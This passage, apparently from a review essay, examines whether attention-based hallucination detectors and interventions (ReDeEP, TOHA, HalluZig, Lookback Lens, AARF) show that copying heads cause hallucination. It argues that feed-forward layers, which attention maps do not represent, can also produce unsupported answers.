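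In 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, the source score was higher for truthful responses than for hallucinated ones. This uniformity suggests that the score depends little on what individual heads do. Every head's score uses the same final vectors, and the head only determines which source tokens enter the average. If truthful responses generally resemble their sources more closely, almost every head will show the difference. The size of the difference correlated at 0.41 with how strongly a head copies, so copying accounts for about 17% of the variation between heads.

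The mixture of tasks in RAGTruth may also have contributed. Bazarova and colleagues tested the ReDeEP detector with Llama-2-7B and found an AUROC of 0.68 on the whole collection, but only 0.54 on the MS MARCO part and 0.52 on the CNN/DM part. Some of the difference between hallucinated and truthful responses in the pooled data could therefore be a difference between business descriptions and the other two tasks.

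The intervention avoids this problem by comparing the effects of different changes on the same responses. Sun and colleagues added noise to the attention of copying heads and, as a control, to that of other heads. Separately, they amplified the output of the later feed-forward layers most closely associated with hallucination, with other feed-forward layers as a control. They then measured the model's loss on truthful responses, which rises as the model gives their words lower probabilities. Disturbing the copying heads or the selected feed-forward layers raised the loss significantly more than disturbing their controls.

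This is evidence that copying heads help a model produce truthful text, but it doesn't show that their failure causes hallucination. A higher loss means that the model is less likely to write that exact response. It might instead write an invented detail, a correct paraphrase or nonsense. Truthful responses often repeat words from the source, so disturbing the heads that copy words would raise the loss even if the model remained faithful in other ways. A test of whether their failure causes hallucination would need to have the disturbed model write new responses and check them against the source.

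In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024), Wu and colleagues identified a small set of attention heads that copy relevant information from long texts and switched them off. The models then failed to find a sentence planted in a long document and made up answers, while switching off random other heads had little effect. This shows that a model needs these heads to retrieve a planted fact, but not that the same heads have failed when an undamaged model adds an unsupported detail to a summary.

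Another way to test the explanation is to change a model to reduce hallucination. Sun and colleagues also built AARF, which strengthens the contribution of copying heads and weakens that of the selected feed-forward layers, and they report that it makes Llama models more truthful. Because AARF changes both, we can't tell how much of an improvement is due to attention. Chuang and colleagues instead reduced hallucination by using Lookback Lens to choose between possible continuations of a text. This is a practical use of a detector, but it leaves the model's attention unchanged and would work with any sufficiently accurate score.

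Bazarova and colleagues say their findings on copying heads agree with those of Sun and colleagues. Both papers identify copying heads as important, but they describe different failures. In TOHA's account, the heads attend to the wrong place because there is nothing for them to match. Sun and colleagues conclude that this happens only occasionally, and that more often the heads attend to the right information but the model loses it later. If they are right, many ungrounded answers have attention maps that look normal. That would fit TOHA's modest score of 0.65 on MS MARCO with the same Llama model.

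### What attention maps leave out

Feed-forward layers hold about 4.3 billion of the 6.7 billion parameters in Llama-2-7B, and research on stored knowledge has found that models rely on them to recall facts. Attention maps do not represent these layers. Suppose a listing says that a restaurant closes at 9, and a copying head gives the "9" an attention weight of 0.9 as the model writes the closing time. If a later feed-forward layer strongly favours "10", the model may write "10" anyway, and the attention weight would be the same as if it had written "9".

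Samaga and colleagues acknowledge that HalluZig cannot detect failures that arise only in the feed-forward layers. The other attention features have the same limitation, which applies most to questions without a source, where the model has to recall the answer from its training.

Feed-forward layers can affect attention maps indirectly. They change each token's vector, and the heads in the next layer compute their queries and keys from the changed vectors. Uncertain recall in one layer might therefore alter attention in later layers, which would explain how attention features can detect wrong answers without measuring their cause. The last feed-forward layer is an exception, because no attention heads come after it. If it causes the model to write a wrong word, the attention maps can't reflect this until the model processes that word as input.
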